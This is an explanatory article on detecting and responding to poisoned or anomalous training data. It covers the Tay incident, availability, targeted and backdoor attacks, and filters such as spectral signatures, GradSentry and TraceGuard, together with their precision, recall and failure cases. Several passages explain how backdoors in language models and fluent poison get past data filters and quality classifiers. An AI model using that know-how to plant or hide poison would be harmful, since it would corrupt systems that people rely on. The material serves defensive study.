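# Automated responses to anomalous data in machine learning pipelines: removing, correcting and limiting contributions from suspicious users

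## What counts as an anomalous contribution, and what can be done about it?

Many machine learning systems learn from data supplied by people outside the organisation that runs them, such as mail users who report spam, shoppers who rate products and hired workers who label photographs. A contributor is any person, account, device or organisation whose data can change what a model learns. An anomaly is data or behaviour that departs from what the system's operators expect. A mitigation is the action that operators or their software take after a detector flags an anomaly. They may delete the item, repair it, give it less weight or hold it until someone has reviewed it. Detection and mitigation are separate steps, but a response that is hard to reverse needs a more reliable detector than one that is easy to reverse.

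Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early and well-known case of outsiders changing a system through what they typed into it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study. Tay imitated the speech of a young American woman and was supposed to get smarter the more people talked with it, as Fortune (2016) reported on launch day. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. In a later guide to securing machine learning, Microsoft describes the incident as data poisoning, in which users combined a "repeat after me" function with racist and offensive language and Tay repeated whatever they gave it. A company spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised that Friday.

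A model can repeat a sentence on command without changing, so repetition alone is not learning. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating charged messages of its own, which sounds more like learning, but Microsoft does not say in its guide how much of the damage came from each. Switching off the function that repeats text stops the repetition, but if the model has already learned from the material, blocking the users who sent it comes too late.

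Data poisoning means supplying training data to make the resulting model behave wrongly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts such attacks by the damage they do. An availability attack makes the model worse overall. For example, an attacker sends spam filled with words from ordinary email, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to block ordinary email. A targeted attack changes the output for a few chosen inputs. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, gives the example of someone who submits an antivirus program as malware so that other people's computers will treat it as such.

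A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, as when a classifier reads every road sign correctly except those with a yellow sticker. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE, covers mainly backdoors, so "poisoning" has a narrower meaning there than in the NIST taxonomy. Researchers measure backdoor attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If 90 of 100 stickered signs get the attacker's label, the rate is 90%.

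### One contribution, from submission to release

An imaginary mail provider retrains its spam filter every night on its users' reports. One account marks a message full of prescription-drug names as "not spam".

When a user submits a report, the provider sees the account, the device and the time as well as the report itself. It can refuse the report or apply a rate limit, which caps the number of reports it accepts from one account in an hour. Marshall and colleagues want security reviewers to start even earlier, by asking who can contribute to the training data.

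Next, simple automatic checks test whether the drug report has the right format, and others look for content that differs from the rest. *Machine learning principles*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives as examples a detector for hateful words, average pixel values for images, and a search for outlying data points. If the report fails a check, the provider can discard it, change its label to "spam", or quarantine it outside the training data until a person or program has checked it.

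Once the report is in storage, what the provider can do about it depends largely on the records kept with it. The NCSC recommends version control that logs which user changed a dataset and when, and that can restore earlier versions. A provider that stored the drug report without its account name can still delete that report, but cannot find the forty others that the same account sent. This stage also suits a contribution cap, which is a fixed limit on how much any one contributor can add. For example, the training set might take at most twenty reports from each account, however many are in storage.

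Training adjusts the model's parameters using the report and thousands of others, and afterwards nobody can identify which part of the model came from it. The provider can down-weight the report, for example to a tenth of the weight of an ordinary one, or use a training method that tolerates some bad data, such as one that ignores the examples the model fits worst.

Then the provider tests the new filter on messages whose correct labels it knows, and compares the results with those of yesterday's filter. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability attacks usually lower the standard measures of performance. A backdoor or a targeted attack affects so few inputs that the overall measures may barely change. If the results look wrong, the provider can keep yesterday's filter running while it investigates.

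The last stage is release, perhaps to a small group of users first. After release, the remaining options take more work. A rollback restores a version of the model or dataset from before the suspect data arrived. Retraining builds the model again without that data. Machine unlearning is meant to make the trained model behave as if it had never used the data, without full retraining.

Some systems keep learning while people use them. The NCSC calls this continual learning, and applies the term to any system whose behaviour depends on data collected during operation. Such a system can pass through all the stages from submission to release in minutes rather than overnight, which leaves little time for a person to step in.

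In federated learning, contributors train on their own devices and send only model updates. A phone, for example, sends adjustments to a keyboard's word predictor while the messages stay on the phone, so the server has a long list of numbers to check and no text. *Data Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that a hostile contributor controls the data, the labels and the update. It adds that some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that masks each update for privacy, which prevents the server from screening updates one by one. When the server can see individual updates, it can use robust aggregation, which combines them by a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far. One such rule is to take the median, which for 1, 2, 2, 3 and 900 is 2, whereas the mean is 181.6.

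### Attack, fault or honest difference

The drug report could have several explanations. A pill seller may have opened the account to train the filter to let his advertisements through. A bug in the mail app may send "not spam" when the user presses "spam". Or the user may be a pharmacist who handles messages like this one every day at work.

All three reports produce the same stored record, with the same words and label, but each needs a different response. The seller's report should be removed, and the provider should check what else his account sent. The buggy app's report needs its label reversed, and the app needs to be fixed. The pharmacist's report should stay, because a filter that never learns from people like her will keep blocking their mail. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that models are "largely unable to discern between malicious input and benign anomalous data". The NCSC likewise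 says that when datasets change over time, hostile edits can be hard to distinguish from legitimate updates.

Vassilev and colleagues explain that methods for cleaning training data assume poisoned examples typically differ from regular ones. The pharmacist complicates this assumption because she is honest but looks unusual. Clean-label poisoning presents the opposite problem, since each poisoned item can look correctly labelled. In these attacks, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, as when he uploads files to a malware database that labels them by its own methods.

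Better clues often come from outside the contribution itself. If fifty accounts opened on the same morning all send similar reports, they may be Sybil accounts, which one party controls but which look like separate contributors. For example, a seller might invent fifty shoppers to praise his own product. If the odd reports all come from one version of the app, a bug is more likely. Neither clue is conclusive, because a newspaper article can bring in fifty honest newcomers in a morning, and an attacker can be patient. Microsoft warns that low-confidence malicious data can become trusted over time if there is enough of it and it keeps to the correct format.

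Even when an attack is confirmed, the contributor may not be responsible. Marshall and colleagues describe a company that trains its models on oil-futures prices from a reputable website. An intruder breaks into the site and alters the prices, so the supplier of the poisoned data is also a victim. In other cases there is no contributor to act against. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish attackers who send samples directly to a system from those who leave corrupted data on the web for a program to collect.

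### Wrong flags

A false positive is an honest example or contributor that the detector flags as suspicious, such as the pharmacist. Two ratios describe how a detector performs. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the detector flags:

precision = bad items flagged ÷ all items flagged

recall = bad items flagged ÷ all bad items

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 reports are malicious, and that a detector catches 90 of them (90% recall) but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Since 1% of 99,900 honest reports is 999, the detector flags 1,089 reports in all, of which only about 8% are malicious (8% precision). Low precision is common when malicious reports are rare, which is why the harm from a wrong flag deserves as much attention as the harm from a missed attack.

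Attackers can also cause wrong flags on purpose, so that a harsh automatic response harms the honest contributors it was supposed to protect. Marshall and colleagues describe trolls who misuse certain words until the system bans those words, along with legitimate users whose names match them. They also mention floods of false alarms meant to overwhelm the people who monitor a system.

### The possible responses

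The table sets out the main responses, what each costs when the flag was mistaken, and whether the operator can take it back.

| Response | What the operator does | What is lost if the flag was wrong | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Trains on the item as usual | Nothing; the loss comes if the flag was right | Before training, every other response is still open; afterwards only rollback, retraining or unlearning remains |
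| Remove the example | Deletes one item from the training data | One honest item, which may be a rare and useful one | Yes, if a copy exists; models trained in the meantime lack it |
| Remove the contributor | Deletes everything from one source and usually blocks it | All of that contributor's past and future data, and perhaps the contributor's goodwill | The data, if copies exist; the person may not come back |
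| Correct the data | Replaces a label or value with a presumed right one | A true value, with a false one in its place | Only if the original value is still on file |
| Cap everyone | Limits how much any contributor can add, with no need for a flag | Whatever prolific honest contributors supply above the cap | Yes, for surplus data in storage; not for data refused at submission |
| Limit the suspect | Down-weights or rate-limits one contributor | Part of an honest contributor's influence | Yes, for later training; refused contributions are gone |
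| Quarantine | Holds the item out of training until a check | Time, and the item's value if it goes stale | Yes, by releasing the item |
| Roll back | Returns the model or dataset to an earlier version | Every honest contribution and improvement since that version | Yes, if the newer version still exists |

Whether an operator can undo a response depends more on record-keeping than on the type of response. Deleted data can be restored if there is a backup, much like quarantined data, but quarantined data that nobody ever reviews is effectively deleted. Restoring data also can't reverse what a model trained without it has already done. An operator can restore the pharmacist's reports on Friday, but the filter will already have blocked her mail from Monday to Thursday.

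### Who chooses the response

Software may carry out any of these responses within milliseconds, whether a person or a program selected them. In one arrangement, a program selects the response by using an account's history to estimate how likely its reports are to be bad, and gives the drug report a weight of 0.3. Nobody decided that reports of this kind should count for 0.3, and next month, with more history, the program may raise the weight to 0.6.

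A playbook, by contrast, is a written rule that prescribes a response for each kind of anomaly. For example, it might quarantine reports on drug-related messages from accounts less than a week old. The software applies the rule unsupervised, but a person chose the response beforehand, and colleagues can read, dispute and rewrite it. Its weakness is that the people who write it have to foresee each case. If they forgot about pharmacists, the rule quarantines every new pharmacist's reports on drug-related messages.

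A reviewer looks at the particular case and decides how to respond. They can notice that the account belongs to a hospital, or write to the user for an explanation. Playbooks and reviewers are both forms of human-mapped mitigation, in which a person chooses the response, either in advance or after seeing the case.

The boundaries between these arrangements are not sharp. People set the thresholds even in a system that chooses for itself, and a reviewer who clicks "accept" on four hundred recommendations a day is hardly choosing. Many pipelines combine the arrangements, for example by letting software handle routine flags and calling in a person when a measurement drifts past a set amount. The NCSC suggests this trigger for systems that keep learning in use.

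## How well does removing flagged examples work?

Deleting flagged examples and training on the rest is the simplest of these responses. In published tests, these filters have caught anywhere from none to all of the poisoned examples. They work best when the poisoned examples share some feature that ordinary ones lack, and when the operator knows roughly how many there are. An operator facing a new attack may not know how many poisoned examples there are or whether they share such a feature.

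### Three early rules

Later filters build on three rules that date from between 2008 and 2018. The simplest measures how far an example lies from the centre of its class, which is the average of all the training examples with the same label. The operator picks a radius, and the filter deletes whatever falls outside it. In symbols, the filter keeps an example x with label y only if

‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r(y)

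where μ(y) is the class centre and r(y) is the radius. Suppose the mail provider describes each message by two numbers, its count of drug names and its count of links, and "not spam" messages average 1 and 2. The pharmacist's message has nine drug names and two links, so it lies 8 from the centre, and a radius of 5 excludes it. A pill seller who names two drugs and adds three links is only about 1.4 from the centre, and his message stays.

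*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calls this the sphere defence and combines it with a slab defence, which deletes examples that lie too far along the line between the centres of the two classes. The slab defence ignores differences that don't help tell the classes apart.

Reject On Negative Impact, a rule from 2008, looks at what an example does to the model instead of what it looks like:

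1. Train a model on a small trusted set and count its errors on test messages with known labels.
2. Add the candidate example, train again, and count the errors again.
3. Reject the candidate if the errors rise by more than a set amount.

Suppose the model gets 30 of 1,000 test messages wrong without the seller's report and 38 wrong with it. A rule that allows at most five extra errors would exclude the report. The pharmacist does better under this rule than under the distance rule, because a message can be unusual without causing errors.

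One drawback is that retraining takes a long time. At one second per training run, 100,000 reports take about 28 hours, which is too long for a filter that the provider rebuilds every night. The rule also judges examples one at a time, so it can accept 500 reports that each do no measurable harm but together do a lot. And it needs trusted examples to start from, which not every operator has.

The newest of the three is the spectral signature, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed for backdoors. It relies on the network's learned representation of each example, meaning the list of numbers that a late layer computes just before the network settles on a label. A network that has learned a backdoor treats the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label, so the trigger stands out far more in these numbers than in the original image. The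 method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, poisoned examples included.
2. For each label, collect the representations of its examples and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, known as the top singular direction.
4. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, squared.
5. Delete the highest scorers and train a new network from scratch.

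If most examples of a class lie within 1 of the average along that direction and the marked ones lie 4 away from it, squaring the distances gives the ordinary examples scores of at most 1 and the marked ones scores of 16.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added a small mark, sometimes a single pixel, to images of one kind, such as planes, and labelled them as another, such as birds. With 500 marked images in the training set, the network gave the attacker's label to roughly 90% or more of marked test images. After one round of deletion and retraining, that share fell to within about a percentage point of the share for a network trained on clean data. The method worked even when it missed some marked images. In the weakest run, 57 of 250 remained, and attack success still fell from 74.2%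 to 2.0%. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, because ordinary photographs differ from each other far more than the mark changes them.

The algorithm deletes many clean examples along with the poisoned ones. The operator must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. Because the operator doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the algorithm deletes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, it deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these are poisoned, so it deletes at least 7,000 clean images, or 14% of the clean data. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at around 92 to 93%, but CIFAR-10 has thousands of similar images in each class. Deletion could do more harm in a dataset with only a few examples of a rare case.

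Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method separates the two groups:

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

Here σ² is a limit on how much each group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The condition requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart when the share is 10%, and about 24.5σ apart when it is 1%. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The formula still shows why smaller amounts of poison are harder to find.

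### What a distance filter can guarantee

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for an upper bound on the damage that any attack could do to a model protected by a distance filter. They treat the problem as a game between a defender with n clean examples and an attacker who knows those examples and the filter. The attacker adds εn poisoned examples, so ε = 0.03 means three for every hundred clean ones. The defender then deletes every example outside the filter's permitted region and trains on the rest.

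The ceiling applies to the model's average loss on new data. Loss measures how badly a model does on an example, and in this analysis it is zero when the model is right by a comfortable margin. Nobody can compute the loss on new data in advance, so Steinhardt and colleagues substitute the loss on the clean training data. Adding the surviving poisoned points to that sum can only raise it, because loss is never negative. For a fixed model, the attacker's most damaging choice is to put every poisoned point at the one permitted spot where the loss is highest. This gives, for any model,

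ceiling = average loss on clean data + ε × highest loss at any permitted point

If the average clean loss is 0.05, ε is 0.2 and the worst permitted point has a loss of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.15. An algorithm then searches for the model with the lowest ceiling. At each step it finds the worst permitted point for the current model and adjusts the model to reduce its loss on that point. Together, these points form a working attack, so the ceiling can be compared with the damage an actual attack can do.

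The ceiling depends on the dataset being large enough for performance on training data to match performance on new data, and on the filter not deleting clean examples that matter to the model. The pharmacist is a problem for the second assumption, because if the spam filter learns to accept mail about medicines from only a handful of honest messages, deleting them changes the result. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a threshold that removes 30% of the data, which is a lot to delete without affecting the model.

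The analysis also covers only attacks on overall performance, not backdoors or attacks on particular inputs. It applies to models with a convex loss, such as the support vector machines in the experiments, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. It does not cover neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training into a poor solution. The calculation needs clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not for certifying a system in use.

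Within those limits, the results for images were good. One dataset contained handwritten 1s and 7s, and the other contained photographs of dogs and fish. Even when the attacker added 30% poisoned data, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4%. The ceilings on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals.

Text was much easier to attack than the images. On 25,000 IMDB film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data (about 750 reviews), all of which passed the filter, raised the error from 12% to 23%. The dataset contains 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a reviewer liked the film. Honest reviews differ in thousands of these words, so the filter's radius has to be large, and an attacker can use all of that distance on words that do affect the classification. A collection of Enron emails sorted into spam and non-spam was also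 easier to attack.

All of these figures are for a filter that uses the true class centres. In practice, the centres have to be estimated from data that may already contain poison. If 100 honest examples are at 0 on a line and the radius is 8, an attacker who adds 30 points at 10 moves the average to 2.3. His points are then 7.7 from the centre, which is inside the radius. When Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with centres computed from the poisoned data, a 30% attack raised the error to 40%. The attack also changed the direction of the line between the two centres, so the slab was misaligned. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify both image datasets, so an estimated centre is acceptable if the operator has good reason to think there is little poison.

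### Newer filters

Newer methods have surpassed all three rules but keep many of the same ideas. SPECTRE (2021) strengthens the spectral method with statistics that are robust to extreme values. Other filters sort representations into clusters and delete the suspicious ones. Spectral scoring is still used as a component, for example as one stage of the federated learning defence in *SCRUB-FL* (2026).

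Reject On Negative Impact judges an example by its effect on the model, which requires retraining. Newer methods usually apply the same idea with less computation. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, but Tran and colleagues noted in 2018 that they do not directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on ordinary test examples. Reject On Negative Impact has the same limitation. More recent filters use gradients, the changes that one example would make to the model's parameters during training.

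*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a language model further on a smaller dataset. It computes each example's gradient for the model's last layer and scores how evenly the gradient spreads over different directions, from near 0 when one direction dominates to near 1 when the spread is even. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example's gradient spreads more because the example has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. The filter looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores, one near 0 and one near 1, and deletes every example that scores above the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, it uses a fixed cutoff of 0.7.

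Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of backdoor, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The filter caught every poisoned example, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations. Without a defence, the rate ranged from about 50% to over 99%.

Precision was lower on one of the datasets, WebQA. Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single figure called F1:

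F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On WebQA, the filter's F1 was around 70%. Its recall was 100%, so an F1 of 71.5% means a precision of about 56%. The filter therefore deleted about 80 clean examples for every 100 poisoned ones, or about 9% of the clean data. Another filter, GraCeFul, which clusters examples by their gradients, missed about 11% of the poisoned examples on WebQA but deleted almost no clean ones. Attack success was zero with both filters, so for these attacks, catching the remaining poisoned examples did not reduce attack success any further.

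The attacks were also fairly easy to spot, because every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. An operator could probably have found most of them by searching for repeated text. More generally, attackers who know how a filter works can defeat it, as Li, Xiao and colleagues found when they tested their own filter in *TraceGuard* (2026).

Filtering before training is now one of several defences against data poisoning. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside methods that reduce the effect of poisoned data during training and methods that repair the model afterwards.

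### Poison that resembles ordinary text

Filters do much worse on language model data when the poisoned examples look like the benign ones. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 benign ones from a set of mathematics questions and answers. The poisoned examples stayed on topic and contained nothing harmful or garbled. Furukawa and Oprea tried three detectors of unusual text, each on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, and set them to flag 2% of the examples, which matches the true share of poisoned ones. They also asked a language model to judge the quality of each question and answer pair.

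The best of these ten combinations, a detector called CVDD applied to the answers, reached an F1 of 0.378, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. It flags two per cent of the 5,140 examples, or about 103. Deleting them removes roughly 38 poisoned examples and 65 clean ones, and leaves about 62 poisoned examples in the training data. Deleting 103 examples at random would remove about two poisoned ones. Five of the ten combinations caught no poisoned examples.

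These counts are approximate because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which can change both totals substantially. One detector, applied to the questions alone, had a recall of 0.400 and a precision of 0.020. If it flagged about 100 questions, about two of them were poisoned. Those two would be 40% of all the poisoned questions, so removing duplicates would have left only about five.

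Another approach deletes the examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model fits worst, on the theory that the model learns the normal task faster than the poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this against an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The training set had 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Deleting the 5,000 with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, slightly fewer than the 50% expected from deleting 5,000 at random. The paper suggests that the poisoned refusals were easy to fit because the model had already learned to refuse requests during its earlier safety training.

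Filters may miss poisoned examples even when the defender knows more about the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested data filters with a defender who was watching for poison but did not know its form, and with one who knew both the target and the exact mechanism. In the second case, one of the filters was a language model that read samples after being given a full description of the attack. The paper concludes that poisoning can survive defences that act only on the data.

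Developers already use automatic filters to select good-quality text from web crawls. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared the shares of poisoned and clean text that such filters keep. For three published attacks, including backdoored reviews and poisoned computer code, the shares never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and some filters kept more of the poisoned text than of the clean text. The paper also tested a widely used quality classifier, which kept 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies corrupted text to web crawlers, but only 11.2% of real English web pages. Fluent, well-organised text scores highly whether or not it is true. These filters were not designed to detect poison, so the results mainly show that developers should not rely on them for that purpose.

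### How much to remove

Even when a filter ranks examples well, the operator must choose how many to delete. Deleting too few may leave enough poison for the attack to work, while deleting too many removes honest data without any benefit. For example, if 20% of a dataset is poisoned and the operator always deletes the most suspicious 5%, even a perfect ranking removes only a quarter of the poison.

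Li and colleagues built TraceGuard, a filter that automatically sets how many examples to remove. It works on images paired with text, such as photographs and their captions, and runs before training. It compares each pair with the rest of the dataset using six measurements, including whether similar images have similar captions, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase would make a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard combines these measurements into five rankings and counts how many place an example in the top 10%.

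TraceGuard then tries several cutoffs. For each one, it calculates the average count among the examples above the cutoff minus the average among the rest, subtracts 2 from this difference, and multiplies the result by the fraction of data above the cutoff. It chooses the cutoff with the highest value. If the difference is 3.5 for the top 5% of examples, the value is 0.05 × (3.5 − 2) = 0.075. If it is 3 for the top 10%, the value is 0.10 × (3 − 2) = 0.10. If it is 2.2 for the top 20%, the value is 0.20 × (2.2 − 2) = 0.04, so TraceGuard would choose 10%. A last step can replace this selection with a better one, such as all the examples that share an unusual phrase.

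Li and colleagues tested the TraceGuard filter on 19 attack configurations. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, while the best rival filter they tested removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. After filtering with TraceGuard, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations. Choosing the right examples to delete mattered more than deleting many. Against a backdoor attack called BadCLIP++, deleting the same number of examples at random left the attack success rate above 87%, whereas TraceGuard reduced it to about 4%.

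The results are less consistent when the share of poisoned data varies. The table shows results from Li and colleagues' tests, including some on data with no poison. The losses of clean data in the first two rows are calculated from the other figures.

| Attack and poisoned share | Data removed | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, 20% | 20.07% | All | About 0.1% |
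| BadCLIP++, four shares below 5% | 10% | None | Just over 10% |
| TokenSwap, 25% | 50% | All | One third |
| TokenSwap, 50% | 50% | 92.13% | 7.87% |
| No attack, one data source | 5–10% | None present | 5–10% |
| No attack, mixed sources | 20% | None present | 20% |

When BadCLIP++ poisoned 20% of the data, the adaptive cutoff reduced the attack's success rate from 99.20% to 4.00%, while a fixed 5% cutoff left it at 97.60%. At the four poisoning rates below 5%, the filter deleted a tenth of the data, all of it clean, and removed none of the poisoned examples.

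TraceGuard can work even when little of the data is poisoned. In the main comparison, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ examples, which its removal figures imply made up only about 0.3% of the data. More poison did not always help. Against the Concept-Guided Backdoor attack, the filter caught all the poisoned examples when they made up 10% of the data but only 3.38% of them at 20%, where attack success was still 90.35%. Li and colleagues drew new samples of clean and poisoned examples for the tests with varying shares of poison, so the rest of the dataset changed as well, and each result in those tests comes from a single training run. Swapping the pretrained model that supplies the filter's measurements for a close relative also cut the share of BadCLIP++ examples caught from 100% to 1%. An operator who sees TraceGuard delete 10% of a dataset therefore can't tell from that number whether the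 dataset contains no poison, a little that the filter missed, or a lot that it caught.

Knowing the true share of poison doesn't guarantee that a filter will find it. Li and colleagues used TokenSwap to poison 50% of the data, then compared the full filter with a simpler version that was given the correct amount and deleted the top half of its initial ranking. Both removed half the data, but the simpler version caught only 50.80% of the poison and left attack success at 20.33%, against 4.40% for the full filter. Furukawa and Oprea's detectors also had the correct amount as a target, but they missed most of the poison.

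Catching most of the poisoned examples doesn't guarantee safety either. The filter caught 91% of them in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but attack success after retraining was 94.0%, slightly higher than the 93.1% without any filter. In a separate check, deleting only the poison that the filter had found left attack success at 78.98%, while deleting all of it reduced success to 1.55%. GraCeFul missed a similar share of the poison on WebQA, yet the attack there stopped working completely. Operators can only find out whether the remaining poison still works by training a model on the filtered data and testing it, and to test for a backdoor they would need to know or guess the trigger.

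Deleting flagged examples can also lower a model's ordinary performance even when every flag is correct. When Li and colleagues deleted only poisoned examples in a test of an attack called Shadowcast, performance on clean inputs fell from 90.17% to 69.67%. The model had apparently been learning something useful from the poisoned examples as well as the attack. Searching the deleted data for honest examples to restore would not have reversed the drop, because it contained none.

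The tests without any poison are the most relevant to honest contributors. In the mixed dataset, which drew equally on four sources, the filter deleted 20% of the data overall. It deleted 5.73% of the examples from COCO's validation set, a collection of captioned photographs, but 41.42% of those from CC3M, whose images and captions come from the web. If each source were a contributor, the one behind CC3M would have lost two fifths of its data without doing anything wrong, and an operator who chose whom to block by counting deletions would start with an innocent contributor. Li and colleagues warn against treating a deletion as proof of malicious intent.

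## When should everything from a contributor be removed?

An operator can judge a contributor's data as a whole, rather than one example at a time, by checking whether it looks wrong or harms the model. Removing all of it works best when a bad contributor's data is nearly all bad, and when removing an honest contributor by mistake would do the model little harm.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose honest users mark half of all borderline messages as "not spam", while a pill seller marks 60% of them that way. One report isn't enough to tell the seller from an honest user. In 100 reports, the provider would expect an honest user to mark about 50 messages as "not spam", give or take 5, so 60 looks odd. In 400 reports it would expect 200, give or take 10, so 240 is very unlikely to be chance. To stay within two of those margins, the seller has to keep closer to the honest rate as he reports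 more, marking at most 60% as "not spam" over 100 reports and 55% over 400.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, put this on a mathematical footing. They imagine many sources that each supply k samples, such as phone users whose typing shows which word people mean by a given misspelling. A share ε of the sources is bad and can send anything, even after seeing the honest data. The task is to estimate how often each word occurs, and the error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true frequencies. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can reliably get the error below

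2η + ε ÷ √(2k)

where η is the most that an honest source may differ from the true frequencies. They also describe a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

Jain and Orlitsky point out in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) that an attacker who can corrupt a share β of individual data points can force an error of at least β. If a tenth of the data is bad, that minimum is 0.1. If the bad tenth comes from a tenth of the sources, each with 50 samples, and the honest sources are all alike, the minimum is 0.1 ÷ √(2 × 50), or 0.01. Qiao and Valiant could guarantee their result only when fewer than about one source in 900 was bad, and their algorithms are slow. Jain and Orlitsky found a faster algorithm that works for any bad share below half, and tested it on simulated data with up to 49% bad sources. *A General Method for Robust Learning from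 Batches* (2020) extends the approach to sorting items into two classes, as a spam filter does.

The η in the formula does not shrink as contributors send more data, so if honest sources differ from one another, some error remains however many samples each one supplies. Each further report from the pharmacist makes it clearer to the provider that she differs from other users, but gives no evidence of why.

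Once half of the sources are bad, the bad ones can behave exactly as honest sources would if the true frequencies were different, and nobody can tell from the data which half to believe. Qiao and Valiant mention that the operator can get around this by bringing in a small amount of verified data or by accepting a method that returns several candidate answers.

Judging sources also lets one decision cover many items. When the provider concludes that the seller's account is bad, it can delete all his reports, including those that no filter would have flagged. The main drawback is that the same decision can delete good data. If an intruder takes over an account with three years of honest reports and sends forty bad ones overnight, removing everything from the account deletes the honest reports too. Timestamps can separate the two only if someone can work out when the takeover happened.

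### Testing what each source does to the model

Reject On Negative Impact removes an example if the model gets worse when it is added. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, apply the same idea to whole sources. They rely on provenance data, which records where each item came from: the device, its software version, the account, the time. They assume that an attacker can control some of the sources but cannot forge these records. The method has four steps:

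1. Group the untrusted data by one provenance feature, such as the account.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data, and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both models on a small set of trusted examples.
4. If the model without the group is more accurate, delete the group permanently, then move on to the next one.

The feature used to group contributions affects which problems can be found. Grouping by account could expose the pill seller. The bug that reverses users' reports might affect only one or two reports per account, but grouping by app version could expose it.

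The method also requires far fewer retraining runs than testing each example separately. If 100,000 reports come from 2,000 accounts, it takes about 2,000 runs instead of 100,000. At one second per run, that is 33 minutes instead of 28 hours.

Baracaldo and colleagues have a second version of their method for operators with no trusted data. It randomly splits each group's data evenly between a training set and an evaluation set, then tests a group by removing it from both. A small simulation with 200 honest points and 30 poisoned ones shows why the group must be removed from both sets. Removing the poisoned points from only the training set moved the model's dividing line from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But the poisoned points still in the evaluation set then counted as errors, so measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% and the bad source looked useful. When the poisoned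 points were removed from both sets, measured accuracy was 93%. The method needs provenance records to identify which evaluation points to leave out.

They tested the version with trusted data more fully. In one simulation, ten honest devices and two bad ones supplied 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned. The filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to perfect removal. One likely reason it needs so many is that its rule leaves no margin for chance. The filter removes a group if the model does even slightly better without it, and on a small trusted set a single example can make that difference.

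The next table gives the final model's accuracy, in per cent, when each device supplied 50 points. There are two classes, so 50% is no better than guessing. The single-example filter is an improved version of Reject On Negative Impact.

| Bad devices | No defence | Single-example filter | Source filter | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.79 | 89.04 | 83.43 | 93.06 |
| 20% | 62.09 | 65.91 | 72.84 | 92.98 |
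| 30% | 50.15 | 50.62 | 73.02 | 92.64 |
| 50% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 92.47 |
| 70% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 91.36 |

When few devices were bad, removing whole sources did more harm than leaving the poisoned data in. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that a false positive on a large group can be very harmful, and here each one would have removed 50 good points. When 20% or more of the devices were bad, the source filter was clearly better than the single-example filter, though it still fell well short of perfect removal. When half were bad, the source filter still helped a great deal in this test, but neither filter helped in another test with 100 points per device.

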